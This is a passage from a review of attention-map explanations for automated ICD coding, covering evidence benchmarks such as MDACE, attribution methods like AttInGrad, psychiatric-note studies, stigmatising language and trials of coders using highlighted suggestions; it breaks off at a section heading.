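Human marks also vary between annotators. A second annotator, also with a medical degree, marked some of the codes in 13 of Li and colleagues' summaries. The two annotators' tokens matched with an F1 of 53.3, and their exact spans with an F1 of only 31.6. The second annotator marked about 80% of the first one's tokens, plus many others. Gemini's F1 of 37.3 therefore looks better when compared with the agreement between annotators (53.3) than with a perfect score of 100.

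The annotators found no supporting text for 199 of the 2,422 codes that the hospital had assigned. The unsupported codes included F32.9 in one summary and F41.9, an unspecified anxiety disorder, in another. Li and colleagues attribute most of these cases to coding errors by the hospital. A label-wise model would still produce an attention map for each of these codes.

Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, had already released the first public dataset of this kind, built on 302 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. Professional hospital coders marked enough evidence to justify each code, 3,934 spans in all. A second team of professional coders, who specialise in billing for individual clinicians' services, marked all the evidence they could find, but for only 52 of the admissions, because this takes much longer. The spans average about two tokens, less than half as long as those of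 Li and colleagues.

Before starting, two coders in each team marked the same three records separately. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), was 0.53 for the hospital coders and 0.24 for the billing specialists. It rose above 0.95 after they discussed the differences. Many of the disagreements were harmless, such as marking the same fact in different places. Others came from codes that are optional for billing and one coder's lack of experience.

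*The Anatomy of Evidence* started from the expectation that the hospital coders' marks would be a subset of the more complete set. In the notes that both teams annotated, they had 331 codes in common, and the hospital coders' evidence was a strict subset of the other team's for only 55 of them. The paper also reports that for most codes, the marked words hardly overlapped with the official code description.

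The coders also disagreed with many of the hospital's codes. They coded each record from scratch in ICD-10, with the original codes available for reference, and Cheng and colleagues converted the results back to ICD-9. The converted results included only 45% of the hospital's codes. Cheng and colleagues point out that more than a third of the records lacked the operative notes a coder needs for procedure codes, and that coding rules have changed since the hospital did its coding.

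This mismatch affects the evaluation of any model trained on the original codes. Li and colleagues tested PLM-ICD on the same admissions with both sets of labels, and its top eight codes had a precision of 78.0% against the hospital's labels and 55.3% against MDACE's. They built their own dataset around the hospital's codes to avoid the problem.

The scores for maps also depend on which codes the evaluation includes. Cheng and colleagues score the evidence for every code in MDACE, including codes that the model did not assign. *The Anatomy of Evidence* does the same, and the better of its two models assigned the right code in only 379 of 586 test cases. More than a third of the highlights were therefore for codes that the model had rejected, and the highlighted words may be evidence against those codes. A coder would never see those maps, but would see maps for wrongly assigned codes, which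 the evaluation leaves out because MDACE has no evidence marked for them.

### Fewer tokens, better scores

Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off for attention weights by testing different values on 60 annotated summaries. With a cut-off of 0.07, their coding model EffectiveCAN, a convolutional network with label-wise attention, reached an F1 of 47.7 when they ignored position and 36.2 when they didn't. These results look very different from those of Li and colleagues.

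Much of the difference comes from the cut-off. The weights for one code add up to 1, so at most 14 tokens can have a weight of 0.07 or more, whereas Li and colleagues selected up to 200. The two studies also used different models and experts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But how much to highlight matters at least as much as whether attention ranks the words well, and a hospital needs some expert annotations to decide how much to highlight.

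CAML was much less reliable. Its F1 averaged 28.5 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 15.4 because one run produced much better highlights than the other two. In the 2019 dispute, Wiegreffe and Pinter had seen attention vary with the random starting point, and the CAML results show the same effect measured against professional coders.

Training EffectiveCAN's attention on 181 annotated summaries raised the attention's F1 from 47.7 to 56.8 without noticeably changing the model's coding accuracy. In a sample of 50 highlights, this version exactly reproduced 30 of the 33 one-word spans but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. It often found only part of the phrase, such as "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease". This is a concern for psychiatry, where the evidence is more often a phrase than a single word.

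### Punctuation in the spotlight

Such training needs expert marks for every new code system, which is expensive. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to get equally good highlights without those marks. They trained a slightly modified PLM-ICD on MIMIC-III in five ways, ten times each, and compared many attribution methods on the 61 test summaries in MDACE. They still used annotated summaries to set the cut-offs.

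Their own method, AttInGrad, multiplies a token's attention weight by its gradient score. Suppose a full stop has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.1, and the word "mood" has 0.20 and 0.6. The products are 0.03 for the full stop and 0.12 for "mood", so AttInGrad ranks "mood" higher, whereas attention alone ranks the full stop higher.

The table shows each method's average F1 and standard deviation over ten training runs, and how often the method highlighted nothing because every token fell below the cut-off. For F1, a highlighted token counts as correct only if it is in the same position as the expert evidence.

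| Model and method | F1 | Nothing highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 21.1% |
| Standard model, gradient × input | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 9.5% |
| Standard model, integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 5.2% |
| Standard model, AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 3.0% |
| Trained on expert marks, attention | 42.2 ± 3.7 | 13.5% |
| Trained on expert marks, AttInGrad | 43.0 ± 1.9 | 1.2% |

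Attention matched the experts' marks better than either gradient method, contrary to the critics' expectations. But its results varied much more between runs, and it highlighted nothing for about one code in five. The two methods combined matched the experts' marks almost as well as the model trained on those marks.

Edin and colleagues also found that when attention did badly, it was often highlighting punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. Such tokens made up 32.2% of the tokens in the summaries but only 5.8% of those inside the expert marks. The training runs in which they were a large share of the most-attended tokens had the worst scores for both plausibility and faithfulness. Setting the scores of all such tokens to zero raised the F1 for attention from 36.5 to 40.2. AttInGrad still did better, at 42.4, so filtering out these tokens accounts for only part of its advantage.

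They suggest that the encoder stores information about the surrounding text in the vectors of meaningless tokens, and the final attention step then collects it from there. Nothing in the training discourages this, so the tokens used for storage differ from run to run. A highlighted full stop would then accurately show where the model got its information but be useless to a coder. This fits the earlier evidence that a word's vector contains information about much more than the word itself.

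The same idea would explain why training on expert marks helped only the attention-based methods. If the training had taught the model to use better evidence, the gradient methods should have improved too, but they hardly did. Edin and colleagues think the training mostly moved information back to the words it came from. That would still be useful to a hospital, since the highlights would mark readable text.

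The paper also proposes training the model to resist small changes in the input, or to make the same predictions with about 90% of the tokens masked, so that it learns to ignore irrelevant words. The evidence for this is weaker, since nearly all of the improvement came from AttInGrad. With AttInGrad, the masking version scored 41.9 against 41.5 for standard training, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

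Like attention weights, AttInGrad's scores have no sign. AttInGrad was more faithful than the gradient methods as measured by comprehensiveness, but slightly less faithful as measured by sufficiency.

### A highlight close enough to be useful

A coder may only need highlights that land near the right sentence, so an F1 of about 42 may understate their usefulness. *The Anatomy of Evidence* evaluates AttInGrad highlights from two of Edin and colleagues' models this way. For the model trained on expert marks, about 80% of the highlights contained at least one token that the coders had marked.

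Two of the researchers, who had only basic medical knowledge, also read the highlights that did not overlap the expert marks at all. They judged that about half of these contained the same information as the expert marks, usually from another place in the summary. If these are included, around nine in ten highlights would have been somewhat useful to a coder. This estimate may be too high, since a single correct token, such as "pirin" from "aspirin", counts as a match but means little on its own.

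The errors follow a pattern that is relevant to F codes. For a depressive disorder, a model highlighted "depression" and also "anxiety", which often occurs with depression but is coded separately. For other conditions, models highlighted the drug along with the diagnosis, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". The researchers doubt that a drug should count as evidence, but Li and colleagues' annotators freely marked drugs that supported a code. Whether "sertraline" is a good highlight for a depression code therefore depends partly on the evaluators' guidelines.

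The models' probabilities were also a poor guide to whether a highlight was wrong. In the model trained on expert marks, the average probability was 0.61 for codes whose highlight matched exactly and 0.47 for codes whose highlight missed completely, with a wide spread in both groups. Codes with very short highlights were more likely to be wrong than codes with longer ones. This surprised the researchers and might surprise a coder, since a single highlighted word looks decisive.

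A plausible highlight can also be misleading when the code is wrong, because an absurd one would have given the coder a reason to reject the code. Edin and colleagues argue that if a model relied on irrelevant words, an explanation that looks convincing misrepresents what the model did. They want researchers to prioritize faithfulness while also bringing the model's reasoning closer to a coder's.

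### Faults in the faithfulness scores

Faithfulness scores also have weaknesses, some of which affect the results above. Edin and colleagues warn against comparing different models by the area over the perturbation curve, a common measure that averages the fall in a model's output as researchers remove more and more of the top-ranked words. They argue that two earlier studies may have wrongly concluded from this measure that robust models give more faithful explanations.

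The four-chunk note shows how such a comparison can fail. Suppose a second model has the same vectors and attention weights but adds a constant of 2 to the total for the depression code, as CAML does with a constant for each code. Its probability for the whole note is 0.98. Deleting "low mood" lowers the total by 1.02 in both models, but the probability falls by 0.18 in the original model and by only 0.04 in the second. The map is equally faithful in both, but the second model's probability starts closer to 1, where the sigmoid function turns the same change in the total into a smaller change in probability.

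This probably weakens one of Edin and colleagues' results. They report that attention in the model trained on expert marks had twice the sufficiency score (higher is worse) of AttInGrad in their masking model, but this compares two models as well as two methods. The ranking of PLM-ICD, LAAT and CAML by comprehensiveness has the same problem. Comparisons within one model avoid it, including Edin and colleagues' finding that AttInGrad is more faithful than attention and the comparison between keeping and removing tokens in PLM-ICD.

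Even within one model, a good highlight can get a low comprehensiveness score if the note repeats the same evidence elsewhere. Selecting many tokens, as Li and colleagues did, avoids some of this problem, but a high score then shows only that the evidence was somewhere among 200 tokens, which would help a coder less than one correct phrase.

Sufficiency tests use especially unnatural text. Two hundred scattered tokens from a discharge summary don't form sentences, and a model may fail on them for that reason rather than for lack of evidence. A developer relying on these scores should use the same model throughout, compare the highlights with random selections of the same length, and alter the text in more than one way, since the results in *ICE* depended on how it was altered. If coders will use the map, the test should also select about as many words as they will see highlighted.

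## What attention maps show and miss in psychiatric notes

The scores in the previous section come from general hospital records, where a single phrase such as "chf" can often determine the code. Far fewer researchers have drawn attention maps of psychiatric notes. Of the 101 studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed, 36 used hand-written rules, 34 combined rules with machine learning, 15 used deep learning, 10 used older statistical models and 6 used large language models. Rao and colleagues say rules are popular mostly because they are interpretable, since a clinician can read a rule, object to it and change it. Rules also work without thousands of labelled notes, which psychiatric researchers rarely have. Attention maps come from the deep learning studies, and the psychiatric studies that drew them are small.

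### Five diagnoses from 500 discharge summaries

Dai, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Natural Language Processing for Screening Psychiatric Patients*, used 500 discharge summaries, written mostly in English, from the psychiatric unit of National Taiwan University Hospital. Psychiatrists read the summaries and decided which of five disorders each patient had, so the labels are diagnoses made from a chart, not the hospital's ICD codes. Dai and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 400 summaries and tested them on the other 100.

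The table gives the psychiatrists' agreement (Cohen's kappa) and the F-scores that Dai and colleagues report for their leading networks. The number of test summaries with each disorder is calculated from the published recall scores.

| Disorder | Agreement between psychiatrists | Test summaries with the disorder | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 0.91 | 12 | 0.667 to 0.772 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.90 | 12 | 0.667 to 0.772 |
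| Major depression | 0.82 | 57 | 0.667 to 0.772 |
| Minor depression | 0.74 | 17 | 0.545 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.73 | 10 | 0.5 |

The networks did worst on the two disorders that the psychiatrists agreed on least. This may be partly because one of them, bipolar disorder, was also the rarest.

The best network, a hierarchical attention network from the same family as Tran and Kavuluru's ReHAN, reached a micro-F1 of 0.618. Diagnosing every patient with major depression and nothing else would have scored about 0.55 on these summaries. One fine-tuned version of BERT did almost exactly that, finding 56 of the 57 patients with major depression and no cases of the other four disorders. The attention network did only a little better, and a convincing map for one patient with major depression has to be read with that in mind.

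Dai and colleagues also tested a rule that doesn't use attention. A program from their earlier work looked for nine depressive symptoms, such as fatigue and loss of interest, and the rule diagnosed major depression if the program found at least five of them. The rule scored 0.743 for major depression, and 0.776 when people marked the symptoms by hand. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.830, but it missed every case of schizophrenia, minor depression and dementia. The rule was competitive with most of the networks on major depression, and it produces a list of symptoms that a coder can look up in the note.

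### Symptoms, drug names and an ignored examination

In their maps, Dai and colleagues sized each word by its attention weight and put a bar before each sentence to show the sentence's weight. This shows the two weights separately, so the reader does not depend on a scaling rule like Tran and Kavuluru's square root. In a summary that the network correctly classed as major depression, the enlarged words included "depressed", "dysphoric anhedonia" (low mood with loss of pleasure), "distress", "anxious", "obsessive" and "sertraline".

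A psychiatrist would accept several of these words as evidence of depression. The others concern medication, personality or accompanying conditions, and Dai and colleagues regard them as clues that help the model, including some they had never thought of. But their best network, like ReHAN, has one attention map for all its disorders, so "anxious" and "obsessive" may be prominent for reasons largely unrelated to major depression.

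The drug name deserves more suspicion. Dai and colleagues removed the prescription records from the summaries, but drug names still reached the network through the patient's history, and they became important for schizophrenia too. In one summary, a network that started with word vectors pretrained on general text recognised schizophrenia and concentrated its attention on a drug used to treat it. A network that started with random word vectors missed the diagnosis and spread its attention vaguely over the relevant sentences.

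Dai and colleagues link this reliance on drug names to false positives. Lexapro and Zoloft (brand names for escitalopram and sertraline) are common treatments for major depression, but doctors also prescribe them for generalised anxiety disorder. More than half the patients in the collection have major depression, so a patient whose notes name an antidepressant is likely to have it. But predicting depression is wrong for a patient whose only diagnosis is an anxiety disorder, because anxiety is not among the five labels and none of them applies. Dai and colleagues also found influential words whose role they could not explain, including "constipation" and a mention of a mother-in-law.

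The highlights were useful here because they exposed a shortcut that the accuracy score did not show. A developer could measure how much the network depended on drug names by replacing each one with a neutral word and counting how many diagnoses change.

The maps also gave little weight to most sentences of the physical and mental examination, so a coder who follows them will mostly read the history. Dai and colleagues suggest that the lists and laboratory results in the examination section acted as noise. Their simpler networks, which have no attention step, also put larger weights on words from the history, so this emphasis does not seem to be an artifact of the attention weights.

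As with HiLAT, truncation can cut text from the input. The history comes first in the input to the fine-tuned BERT models, so a long history would leave no room for the examination.

The most instructive maps are of a summary that both networks wrongly coded as schizophrenia and that contained the phrase "no more psychotic symptoms". The network with random starting vectors concentrated on the psychotic terms and ignored the words that negated them. The pretrained network passed over the statement and relied on several other terms associated with the disorder. A reader of the first map could spot the mistake at once, since the enlarged words sit next to "no more". The second map would be harder to question, because it does not highlight the statement that should have raised doubts.

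### What shaded words leave out

Negation is only one of the features of psychiatric writing that a word map handles badly. The short notes in this part are invented.

If a note says "Denies low mood or hopelessness", a map for a depression code might shade "low mood" and "hopelessness". In a network that mixes context into each word's vector, the vector for "hopelessness" may or may not reflect "denies". The shading would look the same either way, and the only way to tell is to delete "denies" and see whether the probability of the code rises. The phrase in the Taiwanese summary was harder still, because "no more" also means that the patient used to have psychotic symptoms, so a model that took it to mean "none ever" would be wrong too.

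In a note that reads "Family history: bipolar disorder. Patient well until March," only the heading makes clear that "bipolar disorder" refers to a relative. Dai and colleagues removed headings such as "Family History" before training to shorten the text, so their networks would have received only "bipolar disorder. Patient well until March." If a hospital drew the attention map on the original note, the coder would see the heading beside the shaded words and reasonably assume that it had been part of the model's input.

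A psychiatric note might read, "Low mood for six weeks. Admitted in 2019 after a month of elation and almost no sleep." The attention map for a depressive episode could shade only "low mood for six weeks". Every shaded word would be accurate and current, but the code would be wrong, because an earlier manic episode makes this bipolar disorder (F31). Dai and colleagues give confusing these two diagnoses as an example of why psychiatric diagnosis is difficult. A coding system cannot simply filter out past episodes, since they may determine how to code the present one.

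A note might read, "Low mood, poor sleep and no appetite for four days. Still working full time." The symptoms fit a depressive episode, but ICD-10 normally requires them to last about two weeks, and working full time suggests that the patient is functioning well. An attention map could shade "four days" without showing that it counts against the code. Often the note doesn't state the duration. If a note dated 9 May describes low mood "since 3 May", the coder has to subtract one date from the other, and the map can't shade the result because it isn't in the note.

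Counting symptoms causes a similar difficulty, which the softmax makes slightly worse. Suppose each symptom word in a 100-word history has an attention score of 2 and every other word has a score of 0. A single symptom word gets a weight of about 0.07. If there are five, each gets about 0.056 and together they get 0.28, so each word is marked more faintly even though the evidence is stronger. Five mentions of "low mood" would also get the same weights as five different symptoms, but only the different symptoms would satisfy the five-symptom rule that Dai and colleagues tested.

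A note reads, "Hears voices when using amphetamines. None since he stopped." Hearing voices is strong evidence for schizophrenia on its own, but the rest of the note points to a disorder caused by a stimulant (F15). An attention map for schizophrenia that highlights "hears voices" is plausible in the narrow sense that an expert might mark the same words. The expert would then reject the schizophrenia code because the voices occurred only with amphetamine use, but a map that displays only supporting words cannot show that step.

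A psychiatric note might read, "Six weeks of low mood, early waking and guilt." A code for a single depressive episode depends partly on the note not mentioning any earlier episode of depression or mania. An attention map cannot mark that omission because attention weights apply only to words that are present. The omission is also ambiguous, since the clinician may have asked about earlier episodes and been told there were none, or may not have asked.

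Some psychiatric text tools handle several of these problems separately. Rao and colleagues describe TextHunter, which combines a trained sentence classifier with ConText, a set of rules that detects negation, timing and whose experience a sentence describes. TextHunter has extracted more than 40 mental health symptoms with a median precision of 90%. Another system in their review uses a fine-tuned BERT model to label each symptom or diagnosis as one that a person has, had or does not have, and to record whether that person is the patient or a relative. A coder who saw "hopelessness: does not have, patient" beside a sentence would know that the symptom is absent and that the sentence is about the patient, which shading cannot convey. However, Rao and colleagues report that purely rule-based systems handle negation and uncertainty poorly.

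Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), a team that included Dai, later combined the two approaches in *Augmenting DSM-5 diagnostic criteria with self-attention-based BiLSTM models for psychiatric diagnosis*. They used the criteria in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, to extract symptoms and signs of impaired functioning from discharge notes, then gave these features and the text to a network with attention. The combination identified schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression better than either the rules or the network did alone. On their own, the rules were better for depression and the network was better for the other two. These results suggest that the diagnostic criteria contain information that the network had not learned from the words, at least with the amount of text available to it. A coder can also check explicit features one criterion at a time.

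### The same symptoms under two codes

Anxiety disorders (F41) and adjustment disorder (in the F43 group) show how little the most noticeable words may reveal. In an anxiety disorder, the anxiety is the core of the illness and needs no particular trigger. In an adjustment disorder, the patient is reacting to an identifiable event, such as a divorce or losing a job, and the symptoms normally fade once the patient adapts. Two invented notes make the contrast:

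- "Worried, tense and sleeping badly since he lost his job in March."
- "Worried, tense and sleeping badly for as long as he can remember."

A map that shaded "worried", "tense" and "sleeping badly" would be correct for both notes, but it would be identical for both and so would not help choose between the codes. A good label-wise model might shade "since he lost his job" for F43. The corresponding evidence for F41 is the lack of a trigger, which many notes don't mention. Even a shaded job loss would not be conclusive, because people with long-standing anxiety disorders also lose their jobs.

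Rubio-Martín, García-Ordás and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of psychiatry clinical notes by diagnosis*, trained programs to tell these two groups apart. They collected 12,921 Spanish notes from the psychiatric emergency service of a hospital in León, each describing one urgent assessment. Their best programs were right 96% of the time. That figure rests on far fewer notes than the full collection, so it is weaker evidence that software can separate the two disorders than it first appears.

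Rubio-Martín and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the diagnoses from 1,000 of the notes, and experts reviewed the results. Only 228 notes had one of the two diagnoses, 146 with anxiety and 82 with adjustment disorder. The team held back 30% of these, about 69 notes, for testing, so 96% means roughly 66 right and 3 wrong. Always answering "anxiety" would have been right for 64%. The difference between 93% and 96%, which separates several of the programs compared, is two notes.

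### When the note names the diagnosis

Rubio-Martín and colleagues left diagnostic terms in the notes to test whether a program could work out the right diagnosis from the context. They point out that "anxiety" may appear in a note as a symptom, in the family history or as an additional condition without being the main diagnosis. The test is fair for a program meant for real notes, which contain such terms. But the labels came from the notes themselves, so the answer was generally somewhere in the text.

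A decision tree, which sorts notes by a chain of simple tests, matched two fine-tuned transformers at 96%, likely because a few words were nearly decisive. Rubio-Martín and colleagues did not draw word maps or repeat the experiment with the diagnostic terms removed, so the result does not show how much the programs relied on those terms.

An attention map for a note that states a diagnosis of "adjustment disorder" would probably highlight that phrase. This is close to ideal for a coder, who codes the diagnosis the clinician has stated and could confirm it in seconds, although a text search would find the phrase just as quickly. The map would not be evidence that the model can recognise an adjustment disorder from a patient's story.

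The map would be more valuable when it shaded the wrong mention. If the program assigned F41 and the map shaded "anxiety" in "adjustment disorder with anxiety", the coder would see the mistake immediately. This is the same kind of error as the "depression" and "anxiety" highlights in the general hospital notes of the previous section. It is likely to be common in psychiatry, where the name of one disorder is often also the name of a symptom of another.

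The Spanish descriptions that Ortega and colleagues used are an even clearer case of text that contains its own code. Their full Madrid collection has 145,513 descriptions, a little over half of them with expert codes. Some clinicians had typed an abbreviated ICD code into the free text, and before training a program replaced each abbreviation with the code's full official description. An attention map of the expanded text could shade words that no clinician wrote, and a quotation of those words would not match the original record. Any display for coders would have to trace the shading back to the abbreviation.

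Ortega and colleagues argue that psychiatric descriptions often imply their meaning in phrases that don't match the ICD's wording, such as "feeling empty" or "loss of motivation". Their scores only partly support this, since keyword models did almost as well as the best model. The best model's average F1 per code (0.804) was lower than its micro-F1 (0.866) because it did worse on rare codes, and it missed about 17% of the codes that the experts had assigned. Attention maps would be most informative for descriptions that keyword models get wrong and the best model gets right, because something other than a familiar term must have mattered there.

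The paper's outline lists a discussion of the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but the discussion is actually about the trade-off between computing requirements and depth of meaning. The paper addresses interpretability only by proposing attention visualisation, which would need testing before clinicians could trust it or auditors could accept it.

### Loaded words

Psychiatric notes contain judgments about patients as well as observations, and a model may learn from both. Word highlights could in principle show that a model relies on a word such as "noncompliant" when it should not.

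Most of the relevant evidence comes from general hospitals. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) found stigmatising language in 2.5% of 48,651 admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients. In *Echoes of Biases* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict death from intensive care notes in MIMIC-III and measured the influence of words by deleting them one at a time. Stigmatising words made the predictions worse. Identifying a patient as Black in the model's input lowered the predicted probability of death by about 16%, while identifying the patient as white had almost no effect. With the stigmatising words removed, the gap nearly disappeared.

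An attention map might have highlighted a word like "abuser", but it could not have revealed the gap, which appeared only when the researchers changed the patient's stated race and compared the outputs. Their list of stigmatising words also includes "adherence" and "compliant", which can be neutral or even favourable, so finding a listed word on a map would not prove much either.

Readers of psychiatric notes disagree about which words are loaded. Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2024), in *The Point of View of a Sentiment*, asked ten physicians and ten other people to label 39 sentences about psychiatric patients as negative, neutral or positive. The physicians' majority label was neutral for 54% of the sentences, compared with 44% for the other group. The two groups' majority labels matched for about 80% of sentences, but agreement among all 20 individuals was only fair (kappa 0.32). Sentences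 with "compliant" produced the least agreement. Two people auditing the same map for bias could therefore reach different conclusions about the same shaded word, and the patient might disagree with both.

A word can be stigmatising and clinically relevant at once. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026), annotators judged "unwilling" neutral in one passage and stigmatising in another. One passage they labelled stigmatising, from MIMIC-IV, describes a man who had been "unwilling to eat or get out of bed". A coder looking for evidence of depression would probably want that passage highlighted.

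One proposed remedy for stigmatising language is to rewrite the note before a model reads it. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), a study of how such language skews the decisions of large language models, includes a prompt that tells a model to remove wording that blames patients, doubts them or maligns their character while keeping the note clinically accurate. In psychiatry, removing doubt can change the clinical finding. Rewriting "claims that neighbours are poisoning him" as "neighbours are poisoning him" would turn a possible delusion into a fact. Evidence for a code would also have to come from the original note, because a sentence highlighted in the rewritten version would not be in the record.

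### Bias that no shaded word shows

Some biases don't come from any particular word. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict anxiety diagnoses in children from earlier notes at a hospital in Cincinnati. The models missed anxiety more often in adolescent girls than in boys, with a 9% higher false-negative rate. The researchers used LIME, a word-deletion method, to check whether the models relied on names and pronouns.

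But they also found that boys' notes were on average 500 words longer, and they think this difference in the amount of information, along with differences in wording, probably explains the gap. A word map of a girl's note would show which of its words had influenced the model, but not that the note was shorter than a boy's would have been. They reduced the bias by up to 27% by dropping the least informative sentences and replacing names and pronouns with neutral terms.

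Attention maps normally can't reveal bias in missed diagnoses. If the model overlooks a girl's anxiety, it assigns no anxiety code, so there is usually no map to inspect. To find the bias, a hospital would have to compare the rates of missed codes between groups of patients.

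## Do highlights help coders and clinicians judge a code?

Attention maps are meant to help coders decide whether to accept or reject the codes a model proposes. Some studies measure whether people trust a system more when it shows a map, some measure how long the work takes, and others check whether people accept correct codes and reject wrong ones. Only the last measure shows whether the trust is deserved, because trust and speed can rise while decisions get worse.

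Suppose a program proposes 100 codes and 60 are right, which is roughly the precision of CAML and LLM-Codex. The figures in the table are invented.

| Display | Right codes accepted | Wrong codes accepted | All codes accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes alone | 48 | 16 | 64 | 72 |
| Codes with persuasive highlights | 57 | 28 | 85 | 69 |
| Codes with informative highlights | 57 | 10 | 67 | 87 |

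With the persuasive highlights, the coder accepts 85 codes instead of 64, would probably report more trust and would finish sooner, but makes three more mistakes. The rise in accepted wrong codes, from 16 to 28, reflects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A study can detect this bias only if some suggestions are wrong and the researchers count the responses to the wrong ones separately.

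### What professional coders think of the snippets

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, ran a much larger rating study than the 100-code test of CAML. Kim worked at AKASA, which now sells unattended inpatient coding. The study used 3,813 codes that two models had both predicted for MIMIC-III discharge summaries. One model used attention, and the other was a set of simple linear models trained to imitate an attention model. For each code, both models supplied a short snippet chosen by CAML's rule.

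Six certified coders and two people with no coding experience rated the snippets without knowing which model had produced them.

| Snippets from | Raters | Highly informative | Informative | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Professional coders | 34% | 29% | 38% |
| Attention | Lay raters | 43% | 36% | 20% |
| Linear models | Professional coders | 4% | 6% | 91% |
| Linear models | Lay raters | 23% | 35% | 43% |

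The professionals rejected more than a third of the attention snippets, while the lay raters were much less strict. The published overlap between the groups implies that the professionals agreed with only about half of the lay raters' "highly informative" ratings for attention snippets. In one example, the snippet for a tooth decay code mentions "multiple dental extractions". This may convince a lay reader, but a coder knows that dentists also remove teeth for other reasons.

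These ratings measure plausibility. The raters judged whether a snippet explained a code, so a convincing snippet for a wrong code counted as a success, and some of the 3,813 codes were presumably wrong. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the snippets made coding faster or more accurate. They concluded that their system still needs professional coders.

### Coders at work

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, describe a Taiwanese web tool with a tab for training new coders. When the user clicks a code there, the tool highlights the words whose attention weight passes a threshold. The experiment tested the tool's predicted codes, not its highlights. Eight coders at a general hospital coded some cases unaided and others with the predicted codes shown. Their median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922 with the predictions, while the median time stayed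 at about 5 minutes 40 seconds. Two coders did worse with the predictions, including the one who had been most accurate alone, whose F1 fell from 0.980 to 0.951. With only five assisted cases per group, such individual changes may be chance, but the overall gain is evidence that suggested codes help.

A Chinese experiment by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, did include a heatmap. Nine coders each coded the same ten general hospital records in one of three ways: by hand, with suggested codes, or with suggested codes plus a heatmap, an adjustable threshold and a display of similar past records.

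Coders with either kind of help took 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30% to 40% less than those working by hand. Coders using the full display were slightly slower than those given only the suggestions, but they had higher precision and recall. Senior coders with the full display reached 0.95 on both. With nine people across three modes and three experience levels, one unusually good coder could produce such a difference. The design also cannot separate the heatmap's effect from that of the other two tools.

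The interns gained most from the full display, about 0.25 in both precision and recall compared with interns working by hand. They still did worse than the program alone, so on balance their changes hurt its output. This may be partly because inexperienced people sometimes overrule a program that is right, the opposite of automation bias. Gao and colleagues also found that the display helped coders correct mistakes in the record's own list of diagnoses, especially omissions, but that is a different skill from catching the program's mistakes.

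*MKE-Coder* (2025) compares codes shown with written evidence to codes shown without it. The MKE-Coder program retrieves sentences from the record for each aspect of a code, such as the cause, the site and the symptoms. Two novice and two intermediate coders coded 100 Chinese hospital records from 22 departments in three rounds, with three-week breaks between them. They worked unaided in one round, with another program's codes and no evidence in another, and with MKE-Coder's codes and evidence in the third. Two coders with more than five years' experience set the reference codes.

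Novices were 8.65% more accurate with the evidence than unaided, and 6.66% more accurate than with the bare codes. For intermediate coders, both gains were about 3.3%. The evidence also made coders between 26% and 37% faster, depending on their experience and the comparison. But a different and generally weaker program produced the bare codes, so better codes may explain much of the gain. The evidence consisted of retrieved sentences, so the result is more relevant to quotations than to attention maps.

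The coders said the evidence made them trust the program more and tolerate its mistakes better, because they could see why it had gone wrong. That tolerance is harmless only if the coders still reject the wrong codes.

### Highlights in a working hospital

The largest of these trials took place during routine work at a general hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, assigned ten certified coders to a different way of working each week for 13 weeks. The coders handled 10,688 discharge summaries, by hand or with one of three models. They knew whether they had AI help but not which model they were using. One model, a hierarchical attention network (HAN) from the same family as Tran and Kavuluru's ReHAN, came with highlighted key terms.

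| Model | F1 on the trial's summaries | Time saved | Coders' satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, with highlights | 0.22 | Least | Lowest |
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.53 | Most | Middle |
| BioMistral | 0.75 to 0.78 | Middle | Highest |

All three models saved a significant amount of time, including HAN, even though about two-thirds of the codes it proposed for these summaries did not match the coders' final choices. A time saving is therefore weak evidence that the suggestions are good. The low satisfaction with HAN is also weak evidence about highlights, because they came with by far the least accurate model. Dai, Li and colleagues report that accuracy did not drop overall, but they designed the trial to study time and satisfaction, and it does not show whether highlights helped coders reject wrong codes.

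An earlier paper on the same hospital's interface, *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision*, gives a reason for the dissatisfaction. HAN tended to attend to irrelevant text and sometimes produced completely irrelevant codes, which could frustrate coders. On the test summaries, HAN's F1 for mental disorders (F codes) was 0.611, against 0.833 for the GPT-2 model, so a hospital that chose HAN, the model with the visible map, would have had much worse F codes.

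Suggested codes can save time without highlights. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, gave 15 Norwegian and Swedish coders 20 notes each about digestive diseases, half with five to seven suggested codes and half without. The suggestions cut the median time by 46% on the longer notes and made no significant difference on the shorter ones. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on the longer notes and from 60% to 70% on the shorter ones, but both gains could be due to chance. The longer notes averaged 307 words, about the length of the psychiatric histories that Tran and Kavuluru used, so a similar saving is possible there. A trial of highlights would need one group that sees suggested codes without highlights, because otherwise the measured effect of the highlights would include time saved by the suggestions.

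### How a highlight misleads

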